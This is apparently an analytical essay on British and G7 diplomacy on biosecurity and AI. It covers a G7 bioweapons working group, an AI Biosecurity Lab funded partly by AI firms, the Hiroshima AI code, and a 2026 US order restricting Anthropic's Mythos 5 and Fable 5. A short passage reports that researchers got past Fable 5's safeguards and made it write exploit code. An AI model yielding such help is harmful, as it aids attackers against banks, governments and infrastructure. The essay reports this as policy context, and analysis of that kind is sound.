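Most public information about Britain's biological diplomacy comes from one programme. Sunak's government published the UK Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, which aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030. It treats the health of people, animals and plants together, an approach known as One Health. The strategy has four parts (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and 15 intended outcomes, each with a lead department.

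Keir Starmer's government kept the strategy and published progress reports in June 2025 and July 2026. In the second, the government says it has made progress on all 15 outcomes and will deliver every medium-term commitment by 2028. These are ministers' assessments of their own work. Both reports say in a footnote that some of the work is secret for national security reasons, so it is hard to know whether a short entry describes a small achievement or a large one that officials cannot discuss.

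The entries on the G7 are short. In the 2025 report, the UK government says it worked with partners to secure stronger commitments in the 2024 leaders' communiqué on drug-resistant infections, pandemic preparedness, responsible innovation in engineering biology, misuse of dual-use technology, and biological weapons. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the wording came from the UK. Every member had to agree to it, and a few sentences on biology may not have been very difficult to add to such a long text.

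The UK also raised the subject before the strategy existed. In April 2021, under the British presidency, the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2021) opened its annual statement with a list of recent dangers that included "rapidly evolving biological threats" alongside chemical weapons, conventional arms, sensitive technology and nuclear proliferation. This was a year into the pandemic, so any country holding the presidency would probably have mentioned biology.

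### The bioweapons working group

The UK government made its larger claim in July 2026, when it listed ways it had played a leading role against biological weapons. The list included "Proposing and establishing a G7 working group to focus on bioweapons related risks". The government gave the group's subjects as modern threats, advances in technology, and practical steps to reinforce the international ban. Neither of its two reports includes any more detail about the group.

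The government does not say when the group was set up. The 2025 report does not mention it, even as a plan, although it includes plans for the Australia Group, the Global Partnership and the BTWC. The 2026 report covers July 2025 to July 2026. Most likely, the UK proposed the group and the other members accepted it during those twelve months, under Canada's presidency or France's. The group could be a little older if officials preferred not to mention it at first.

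The bioweapons working group has no published terms of reference, so its mandate has to be inferred from one sentence in the government's report. "Modern threats" could cover Russia, terrorists or both. "Advances in technology" almost certainly includes AI, which the government discusses alongside biology at length elsewhere in the report, but the sentence does not name it. The "international ban" is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC). The French foreign ministry's *The Fight against Biological Weapons* (2026) defines biological weapons as ones that spread living organisms or germs to sicken or kill people, animals or plants, and counts toxins among the possible agents. By that definition, the group's subject ranges from crop disease to assassination by poison.

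Presumably all seven countries take part in the working group, and probably the EU. The government does not say who chairs it, how senior its members are, or whether they come from foreign ministries, health departments, laboratories or intelligence agencies. Its membership matters because the G7 deals with digital issues and weapons through separate channels. The British government has much the same division. Its science and technology department, which is also responsible for AISI, leads on responsible innovation, including the overlap between AI and biology. Its Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre leads on preventing biological weapons, and the working group appears under that heading. If no AI testers attend, the group could discuss "advances in technology" without the people who measure them.

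The G7 bioweapons working group has no known statement, report, project or budget. In the 2026 report, the government lists its plans against biological weapons for the next twelve months, including training for UN investigators, more work in the Australia Group and preparation for the BTWC's 2027 review conference. It does not mention the G7 group, which is odd because it had just created it.

No other G7 government seems to have described the group in public either. This is hard to confirm, since seven foreign ministries publish a great deal and another country might use a different name for the group. By contrast, the G7 made public the Hiroshima Process's drafts, its task force and the names of its pilot participants, and several governments took credit.

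The bioweapons working group probably exists, since the UK is unlikely to have invented a G7 body in a report that the other six members can read. But "establishing" it could mean anything from regular meetings of specialists to a single call at which officials agreed to talk again. There may be a good reason for keeping its work secret, because bioweapons experts discuss intelligence about hostile states and weaknesses in their own countries' defences. A secret group can do useful work, but it can't serve as public evidence that the UK has changed what its allies do.

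### What the group might be

Two other working groups are easy to mistake for it. One is the Global Partnership's, which met in Paris from 11 to 13 February 2026. The International Science and Technology Center, which took part, said the meeting dealt with CBRN threats in general (ISTC, 2026). In its opening statement for the G7 Global Partnership (2026), France said that "the rapid advancement of technologies" was changing the nature of weapons threats. The subject overlaps with the British group's, but nothing published connects the two groups.

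Members of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) set up a working group in 2022 to find ways of strengthening the treaty. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), from CBW Events, a site that reports on the treaty's meetings, records that the group's seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report and that an eighth was due in February 2026.

The best clue to the origin of the British group is a promise the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group made in Ottawa in August 2025 to "seek to implement commitments on biosecurity and biosafety through cross-sectoral, expert-level work". The timing fits, because the British report from two months earlier does not mention the working group. Diplomats might write "expert-level work" if they had agreed to form a group but had not yet settled its details, and "cross-sectoral" suggests that people from outside the weapons channel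 would take part.

The two statements match only loosely, though. The directors wrote about biosecurity and biosafety, which concern the safe handling of dangerous material, mostly in legitimate laboratories, while the British sentence is about weapons and the treaty that bans them. The directors promised to implement existing commitments in "high-priority areas", which they did not name, and the words "seek to" do not guarantee a result. They did not credit any country with the idea. The British sentence may describe the same group, a related one, or work that never began.

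The UK had a plausible reason to want a small group. Seven like-minded countries could agree a common position and then take it to the larger meeting, though they could not amend the treaty on their own. The BTWC has almost 190 members, works by consensus and has no inspectors. CBW Events lists seven subjects before the treaty's working group, including compliance, scientific developments and help for a country under attack. The group also has to make recommendations on two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one for international cooperation. The directors called both mechanisms "long over-due" in Ottawa. By July 2026 the UK government reported provisional agreement on most of the proposals, with some still in dispute.

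The working group may also exist because the G7 leaders have not agreed a joint communiqué since 2024. The UK used to place sentences on biology in those long texts, and a working group lets the G7 continue with the subject without a statement from the leaders. If this explanation is right, the group reflects the UK's difficulty in getting biology onto the main agenda as much as its influence.

The United States also claims to lead in this area. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an international effort to enforce the BTWC, with an AI system to verify compliance. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, the year of the treaty's review conference. An American chair with its own plan could give the British group a purpose or replace it. The UK would have little say, because a working group lasts only as long as the members, and above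 all the chair, want it to.

The UK government's other G7 activity in this field consists of briefings. It says it briefed the G7 along with counterparts in Europe, the Middle East, North America, Asia, NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The briefings covered its approach to biological security, responsible innovation, pandemics and its view of the threats. The 2025 report had promised much the same, with the aim of persuading other countries to treat biology as a matter of national security as well as health. The briefings may well be useful, but the government names no country that changed its policy after one.

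Smaller coalitions have produced more of the traceable results. Laboratories in the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands helped their governments conclude that Russia had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin. The five governments took the finding to the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Sweden and the Netherlands are outside the G7, and the other four G7 countries did not take part.

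With Canada, the United States and Italy, the UK also paid for a project in Africa that brought three more countries into the BTWC and helped 18 countries with their laws. British spending on such projects was small, at just over £5 million for the year across 52 countries, or roughly £100,000 per country. Still, the three new treaty members are a result that anyone can check, and the working group has not yet produced one.

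### What the UK has built at home

British diplomats have more to offer when they can point to laboratories, data and money. The largest sum the UK government has announced is over £1.83 billion for buildings in a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Much of this is for work on natural threats such as foot-and-mouth disease and bird flu. The Weybridge site had not reached its main construction stage by July 2026, so most of these facilities will not be in use for some years.

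Fourteen UK departments and agencies already use the Biothreats Radar, a tool that combines official data with open sources to track outbreaks. Officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, a rehearsal for a pandemic caused by a fictional virus, with thousands of participants from ministers to emergency crews. The government also announced £115 million to strengthen defences against threats from AI, partly by using AI to improve biological security.

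In October 2026 Starmer's successors added the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office, it will use frontier AI to help the country understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It will begin by working on earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The work on countermeasures is close to the 100 Days Mission, which the announcement does not mention.

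HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the lab as part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The lab accounts for £100 million, and the other £65 million is for disease surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, free to hire from industry and to work at the speed of a technology company. A committee of scientists will advise it, though the government had not named any members at the launch. The lab will work with the UK's health security, animal health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator on the rules for AI-designed drugs. Ministers hope philanthropists will also help fund it.

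The headline figure of "up to £300 million" combines different things. The government's £100 million is money. The remaining £200 million is an upper limit on what two companies will supply in kind:

| Contributor | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing power and credits for its models, with trusted access to the most capable relevant ones |
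| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a London company | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

*Trusted access* lets approved users apply a model to work that its safeguards would normally block. For example, a vaccine researcher may need to ask detailed questions about a dangerous virus, which a public chatbot should refuse to answer. The access is probably worth more to the lab than the credits, since a government can buy computing power but not a model that its developer won't sell.

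### Whether the companies' help compromises the state

OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the models that most need testing. If they also supply up to two thirds of the resources of a government-backed lab, critics can fairly object that the government has a reason to be lenient with them.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because AISI, not the lab, tests the companies' models for the government. AISI is publicly funded, and HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it on the same day, more than the government's total contribution to the lab. The companies' credits don't pay for AISI's tests, and none of the lab's initial tasks would give its staff a say in whether a model is safe to release.

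But the same ministers answer for both. Suppose AISI finds that a new OpenAI model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the company wants to release it anyway. Ministers have no simple legal way to stop the release, so they would have to rely on persuasion and publicity. They would also know that a prominent national project runs on the company's credits. Even without a threat from OpenAI, a minister could decide that a private conversation was better than a public warning.

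The lab also increases an existing dependence on the companies. AISI already needs their goodwill to see models early, and now the lab's researchers will build their methods around particular models. The longer they do so, the harder it will be to stop using those models. The Cabinet Office does not say in its announcement how long the companies' promises last, what conditions they carry or whether a company may withdraw them.

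Defenders of the arrangement can reasonably reply that a lab studying defence against AI-enabled threats has to use the best models, which only a few companies make. If the government paid full price, it would still depend on the same suppliers and would have less money for scientists. Credits cannot enrich an official or pay a salary, and two main suppliers are safer than one. Britain's medicines regulator, a more sensitive case, gets much of its income from fees paid by the companies whose drugs it assesses, and most people still trust its decisions.

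Drug companies pay their regulator fees at published rates and cannot stop paying because it has rejected a product. The lab lacks that protection because OpenAI and Anthropic give their credits voluntarily. The government could give it more protection while keeping the credits by publishing the agreements, fixing the commitments for several years and barring any link between the commitments and AISI's findings. It could also keep enough money in reserve to replace one supplier.

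The case for accepting the help is therefore good, provided that AISI stays separate and the terms become public. The arrangement matters for the G7 because British influence on AI rests largely on the credibility of AISI's tests. France has its own developer, Mistral AI, which is not one of the lab's partners. If AISI reported that a Mistral model was dangerous and an OpenAI model was not, French officials would want to know what OpenAI had given the British government and on what terms.

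## The case for voluntary standards set by a small group of allies

The UK did most of its work on AI testing outside the G7, but some scholars and governments think the G7 is the best place to set standards for AI companies. They include John Kirton, the political scientist who directs the G7 Research Group in Toronto, and Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars in Japan. They also include the Japanese government, which has promoted the Code of Conduct since its G7 presidency ended.

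Supporters argue that the G7's seven similar governments can agree quickly, and that most of the leading AI companies are based in their countries. A shared text would let companies meet several countries' rules with the same work. It could start as voluntary guidance, and governments could write it into law or contracts later.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, makes the strongest claim, concluding that AI governance at the highest level "depends on the G7". He contrasts the G7 with the larger G20, whose leaders made five mostly unambitious commitments on AI, out of 195 in total, at their Johannesburg summit in November 2025.

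### Few members, quick agreement

*How Informality Can Address Emerging Issues*, by Morin, Dobson, Kirton and 11 other scholars (2019), sorts international bodies by how formal they are and how alike their members are. The UN is formal and diverse, the EU formal and like-minded, the G20 informal and diverse, and the G7 informal and like-minded. A formal body may have no mandate for a new problem, and a diverse one takes longer to agree. The G7 is therefore well placed to deal with problems that have no precedent or cut across existing institutions, and the paper gives AI as one example.

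Morin and colleagues thought the G7 should define the problem, try out a first solution and then hand over to a larger or more formal body. They cite the Okinawa summit in 2000, where the leaders recognised the need for a new institution to fight infectious diseases, which led to the Global Fund. They also thought the G7 was badly suited to trade and climate change, where many more countries have to take part.

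The Hiroshima Process fits this account well. The leaders asked for talks in May 2023 and published the Code at the end of October. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) notes that the whole policy framework took about six months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first draft to published law.

That comparison is too favourable to the G7, because the EU was writing a binding law with fines. The Bletchley Declaration is a fairer comparison. Its 28 signatory countries included China, so a large group can also agree within months if the text is not binding. But the declaration is short and general. The similarity of the G7's members probably helped most in agreeing on the greater detail in the Code.

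### The companies' home governments

Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that most of the companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. A developer's home government can regulate it directly and is often one of its customers, so the developer has some reason to follow a voluntary code that the government endorses. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* similarly argues that, of all transparency schemes, the Reporting Framework has the most support from states and companies, "especially the United States" and its leading developers.

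This part of the argument depends heavily on the United States. American companies own most of the frontier models developed in the G7, though France has Mistral AI and Google DeepMind is based in London. The G7's main advantage may be that the United States still signs its texts. In February 2025 the United States and the UK refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which more than 60 other governments and organisations accepted. Four months later, at Kananaskis, Donald Trump agreed to a G7 statement on AI that contained 47 commitments by Kirton's count.

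However, Kirton classes 21 of the 24 AI commitments that G7 leaders made in 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 they made in 2025. The United States may have agreed more readily in 2025 because the other members asked for less on safety. But Trump had also accepted the 2018 commitments, so his presence does not fully explain the shift away from risks.

### One text for several legal systems

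Supporters often cite *interoperability*, meaning that a company can use the same work to satisfy different countries' rules. Suppose a Tokyo company has outside experts test a new model and publishes the results. If Japan, the UK and the EU all base their rules on the Code, one report with small changes could satisfy all three. Without a common text, the company might have to run three sets of tests. Bogen and colleagues describe the OECD's Reporting Framework as a similar attempt to spare global organisations duplicate work.

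Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, warns of "eight different sets of national regulations" on what technology companies may carry on their sites, one for each G7 member and one for the EU. For AI law there are closer to five, because France, Germany and Italy all apply the EU's AI Act. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with the policies of those five jurisdictions and found a great deal of overlap, even though the EU had passed a comprehensive law and Japan, the UK and the United States preferred lighter rules for each industry.

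The overlap is partly due to the Code's vagueness, since almost any AI policy is compatible with advice to manage risks appropriately. Habuka and Socol de la Osa admit that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to add an agreed glossary, categories of risk, standard formats for safety and incident reports, common audit procedures and ways for injured people to seek redress. These additions would make the Code more useful but would be much harder to agree on. In *G7 France*, a collection published for the Evian summit, Marconi credits the G7 with giving strategic direction but finds that its members' diverging approaches to AI hold back progress.

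### From voluntary rules to law

Lawyers use the term *soft law* for rules that have no legal force but still influence behaviour. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways the Code could gain more force. A company might follow it to prepare for future regulation, or a customer might write it into a contract. In a negligence case, a court could consider whether the developer had followed the Code's recommendations. Legislators could refer to the Code or copy parts of it. A government could also use its power as a buyer, for example by accepting bids for a hospital system only from developers that report to the OECD. In many cases, this would not require a new statute.

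In April 2024 Japan put the G7's principles for advanced AI directly into its national guidelines for business, which are also voluntary. Officials from the EU, the United States and Japan privately told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the G7's work in 2023 had helped them draft their own rules. According to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament said the G7's Code of Conduct had directly inspired parts of the EU's AI Act, including Article 52 on transparency. But the European Commission's 2021 draft already had an Article 52 on transparency, so the Code can only have influenced later changes to that article.

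The Act's preamble contains better evidence. Recital 110 lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified in powerful general-purpose models, and its wording on CBRN risks is almost identical to the G7 Code's, including the point about lowering barriers to entry. A phrase from the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 had reached European law through the G7 in about a year. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, and those who sign it have to assess CBRN risks. This sequence is the best support for the whole argument, although the EU might well have covered biological weapons anyway.

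Habuka and Socol de la Osa also saw openings for the Code in a Canadian AI bill and in Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's parliamentary session ended, and Trump revoked the order the same month. CSIS counted the order as a result of the G7's work, but Biden signed it on the day the leaders published the Code, so American officials probably drew on the same ideas for both.

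### The record since 2016

Supporters can also point to the G7's longer history of work on AI, which Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traces to a meeting of technology ministers under Japan's presidency in 2016. Italy continued the discussion in 2017. In 2018 the leaders met at Charlevoix in Canada and adopted a Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. Most of it dealt with privacy, skills and public trust, and eight of its commitments promoted gender equality. The leaders also encouraged industry to improve digital security in AI through "voluntary codes of conduct", five years before the G7 wrote one.

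Canada and France then used their G7 presidencies to prepare the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU launched in 2020. It grew to 29 members but never became very strong. Natorski reports that Canada and France dominated its organisation, that its budget was uncertain and that its mandate was unclear. In 2024 its members integrated it more closely into the OECD's work on AI. This resembles the pattern Morin and colleagues describe, in which a small group starts something that a formal body takes over, although the OECD was taking over a body in difficulty.

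Kirton's figures show that the leaders' own interest rose and fell. He also scores how far members kept their promises, known as compliance, for four of the eight summits in the table.

| Summit | Commitments on AI | Compliance with the one commitment assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | 100% |
| US presidency, 2020 | 0 | – |
| Carbis Bay, 2021 | 1 | 94% |
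| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Not assessed |
| Kananaskis, 2025 (AI statement) | 47 | Not assessed in this series |

Average compliance with the G7's AI commitments is 92 per cent, against 78 per cent for its commitments on all subjects, and Kirton concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the average covers only four commitments, none of them about model safety, and three were easy to keep. In 2019 the leaders promised to keep exploring ways to share research, and in 2021 to rally partners around their approach to AI. The 2023 commitment, which got a perfect score, told ministers to set up the Hiroshima Process, and they did. Only the 2018 commitment, on retraining workers, required much of governments, and it has the lowest score.

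In June 2026 Kirton reported 91 per cent compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis. He also reported 74 per cent for the 2018 and 2025 commitments together, which is hard to reconcile with the separate scores.

The history also qualifies the claim about speed. Ministers had been discussing AI for seven years by the time they wrote the Code, and they had the OECD's 2019 principles to build on. Although an informal group can take up a new problem quickly, it can drop one just as easily, and the leaders hardly mentioned AI between 2019 and 2022.

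### The rich countries' club and its friends

The obvious objection is that seven rich countries have written rules for a technology the whole world will use. Morin and colleagues concede that small groups lack the legitimacy of larger ones. CSIS's *Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI* praises what "a small group of close friends" achieved in 2023, but calls the need to include other countries one of the G7's biggest challenges. China dismisses the G7 as an "elite club". People in Kenya use the same AI models as people in Canada, but Kenya's government took no part when the G7 decided what developers should test.

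Japan's reply is the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, launched with 49 countries and regions at an OECD meeting in May 2024. His two successors have kept it going since Japan's presidency ended, which is unusual for a G7 initiative. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025) records that at the first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025, a Japanese minister spoke of wanting to "promote international rule-making" through a shared understanding of the challenges. Japan also has economic reasons. Takaichi told members that she had made AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy" (*The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

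The group had 66 members by March 2026. *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 55 countries and the EU as members in May 2025. Thirty-seven of the 55 countries belong to the OECD, so most members were still richer countries, but the group also included India, Vietnam, Argentina, Kenya and Nigeria. Indonesia and Peru have joined since.

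A separate Partners Community, for companies and other organisations, grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 38 a year later. It includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the World Bank and a few campaigning groups. The partners are supposed to help governments understand the process and encourage developers to report to the OECD.

Joining the Friends Group commits a country to very little. The ministry calls it "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the Hiroshima Process. A member does not have to put the Code into law or make its companies report. Membership does not make those companies eligible to report either, because eligibility depends on the OECD's separate rules. The G7 had finished the Code before the group existed, and the group's published description mentions meetings and exchanges of information but no right to vote on changes to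 the Code.

Of the 66 members, 34 came to the second in-person meeting, held in Tokyo in March 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) records that nine countries took part at ministerial level. Japan was the only G7 country among those nine.

The meeting produced an Action Plan for the year. In it the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists voluntary projects under two headings, AI governance and the use of AI in society, and names who will lead each one. Some are new and fairly concrete:

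- Thailand will hold a workshop with the OECD, Japan and the British foreign ministry to test a policy toolkit and collect views from South-East Asia.
- Singapore and Japan will compare the Code with the guide to AI governance used by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).
- The World Bank and Japan will run an AI Academy, with courses on skills, infrastructure and AI for local languages.
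- SaferAI, a European non-profit, will hold a workshop on how to model large-scale risks from frontier AI.

Other entries describe things that companies were already doing. Anthropic lists its existing transparency website, and Autodesk, a design-software company, reports what it has done "to date". Among the G7 governments, only Japan leads any projects.

The Friends Group only partly answers the charge of elitism. It shows that many governments are content to be associated with the Code, but not that they helped write it. The comparison with ASEAN's guide is more promising, because it could show the G7 where its text does not suit other countries. The World Economic Forum (2025), itself a partner, argues that the process lets countries that are still building their AI institutions adopt shared principles before they regulate. That helps governments with only a handful of AI specialists.

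Another partner, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), asked G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal protection, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Habuka and Socol de la Osa would probably not object, as they also see the Code as a starting point for legislation.

None of the projects in the Action Plan deals with weapons. SaferAI's workshop comes closest, and biology may come up there, but a group open to 66 countries and 38 outside organisations is hardly a place where officials could discuss in detail how a model might help someone make a pathogen.

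## The case for a security group that controls access to the strongest models

Officials can discuss dangerous models more frankly in a small group of allies than in a forum of 66 countries. Some politicians and executives want the allies to go further and share the models themselves. G7 members would use the strongest AI for their common defence and keep it from rivals, above all China. These supporters care less about what a developer promises under the Code of Conduct than about who can use its best model.

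No government has published a full plan for such a group. The idea took shape within a few days in June 2026, when the United States barred foreigners from using two American models just before the G7 summit in Evian, France.

### Mythos and the order of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A bank can use that ability to repair its own weak points, and an attacker could use it to break in. Kirton wrote that the release of Mythos had shocked all the G7 leaders because it showed how vulnerable their governments, armed forces and companies were.

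On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defence. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even within the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down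 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The department gave no details of its concern in the letter. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But if its tests were sound, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese model already had.

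### The leaders' session with the companies

The summit opened on 15 June. The next day, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that the leaders had discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news, and would use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China.

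On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies. Kirton counts it as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business representatives during a summit, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose newest models were still offline. Smaller developers came from the other member countries, including Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) takes the guest list as a sign that the other members do not want to depend on the United States.

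The European leaders accepted that somebody should control powerful models, and they wanted to be included. Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He had pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also said that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes, and that their security agencies should start by cooperating with each other. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of "complementary strengths" on both sides of the Atlantic, according to The National (2026). She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

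Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, which suggests a much wider membership than a group limited to allies. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told reporters that the participants had discussed a "number of proposals". "I think the consensus was we need something," he said.

### What the leaders signed

News reports that day described a joint pledge to coordinate more closely on advanced AI. The pledge is one paragraph in a statement on economic growth, in which the G7 leaders handed out three tasks:

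- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should do this with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
- Cyber security agencies should talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

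The leaders set no deadline for any of this and didn't mention trusted partners or access to models. Elsewhere in the statement they promised to keep working on the risk of "technology leakage" from strategic sectors, the closest they came to the aim of keeping AI from China. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the statement, so it would have been an odd place to announce a scheme limited to a few partners.

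Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, counts 172 commitments in the summit's nine documents and finds none on AI apart from ten on children's safety online. He apparently counts the tasks for finance and cyber officials under economic growth. He thinks one reason is that the United States had not yet decided what it wanted from common G7 regulation. By his count, the leaders also created three new bodies at official level, two to fight drug trafficking through ports and one for critical minerals, but none for AI.

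The G7 leaders did not agree at the summit to test frontier models together. Bitter writes that they unanimously agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and set common standards for assessing AI models. Such an agreement would be a good foundation for a group that tests frontier models together. But the words he quotes come from the leaders' call on protecting minors online, where the G7 said only that research and policy on children's safety benefit from these measures.

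### The order and the scheme since June

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The wording was the same as at Evian, but Anthropic described these partners as "a set of US organizations" and said it was still working with the government to extend access to others in Project Glasswing, including foreign ones. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

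Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more requests that are harmless. The company promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports when someone gets round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It announced no similar promises to the other G7 governments.

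Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) said it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, and called the regulatory environment "ad hoc". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So the United States was already running a rough system of trusted partners, one company and one model at a time, without needing the G7.

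The international scheme has made less visible progress. Macron said after the summit that he expected wider access to American models within weeks. In mid-July Bitter still described the scheme only as a reported US-led coalition, and since then no G7 government appears to have published a list of members, a set of rules or a starting date. Officials may be working on it in private, or governments may have lost interest once Fable was back.

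A second dispute began in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to stop giving new models to AISI, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The administration argued that the United States should be the first to test the systems because their developers were American. Donald Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

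The administration dropped the request about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. By then the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership whose subjects include information on frontier risks, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

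The September request damages the case for a trusted partners scheme more than the June order does. In June the United States shut out all foreigners because of a specific worry about one model's safeguards. In September it targeted the UK's testing institute, which had been helping American companies make their models safer. The UK is one of the United States' closest allies, so if it does not count as a trusted partner, it is hard to think of a country that would.

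### What the allies could do together

Supporters of a security group point out that G7 countries share weak points. Their banks lend to each other and often run the same software. If a German bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a common payments program, the supplier can send the fix to every customer, which makes American banks safer too. Von der Leyen made this point when she said at the lunch that European and American financial systems were interconnected. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026), Macron added that governments needed stronger tools to protect energy, water, communications and health networks, so withholding a model from allies carried its own danger.

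They also argue that common rules would reduce leakage to China. A developer can let a partner use a model without handing over its weights, by running the model on its own computers and closing the partner's account if it detects misuse. This works only if the developer knows who its customers are. If Italy vetted users less strictly than the United States, a Chinese buyer could set up a company in Milan and get access there. If both countries applied the same strict standard, the buyer would be turned down in either one. Each new user would still give spies another account to steal, so the list of approved users would have to stay fairly short. The group also could not control access to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

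Kirton adds a reason for the United States to take part. All the leaders, including Trump, want to stop China from winning the race in AI and quantum computing, and Kirton thinks American companies could persuade Trump that the United States needs its friends' help to do so. Gomez expressed the same ambition when he told the Evian gathering that democracies should build both the most capable AI and the second most capable, meaning that China should not hold second place.

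The argument about shared defence is the strongest of these, because it gives the United States a self-interested reason to share access with allies. But it does not show that the G7 is the right group. South Korea and the Netherlands matter a great deal to the supply of advanced chips and are not members, although both belong to the main groups that coordinate export controls. The United States can also make separate deals with each ally, as it has usually done. The G7's advantages are that its leaders meet every year and that it already has a cyber expert group and regular meetings of finance officials.

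### Access that Washington can withdraw

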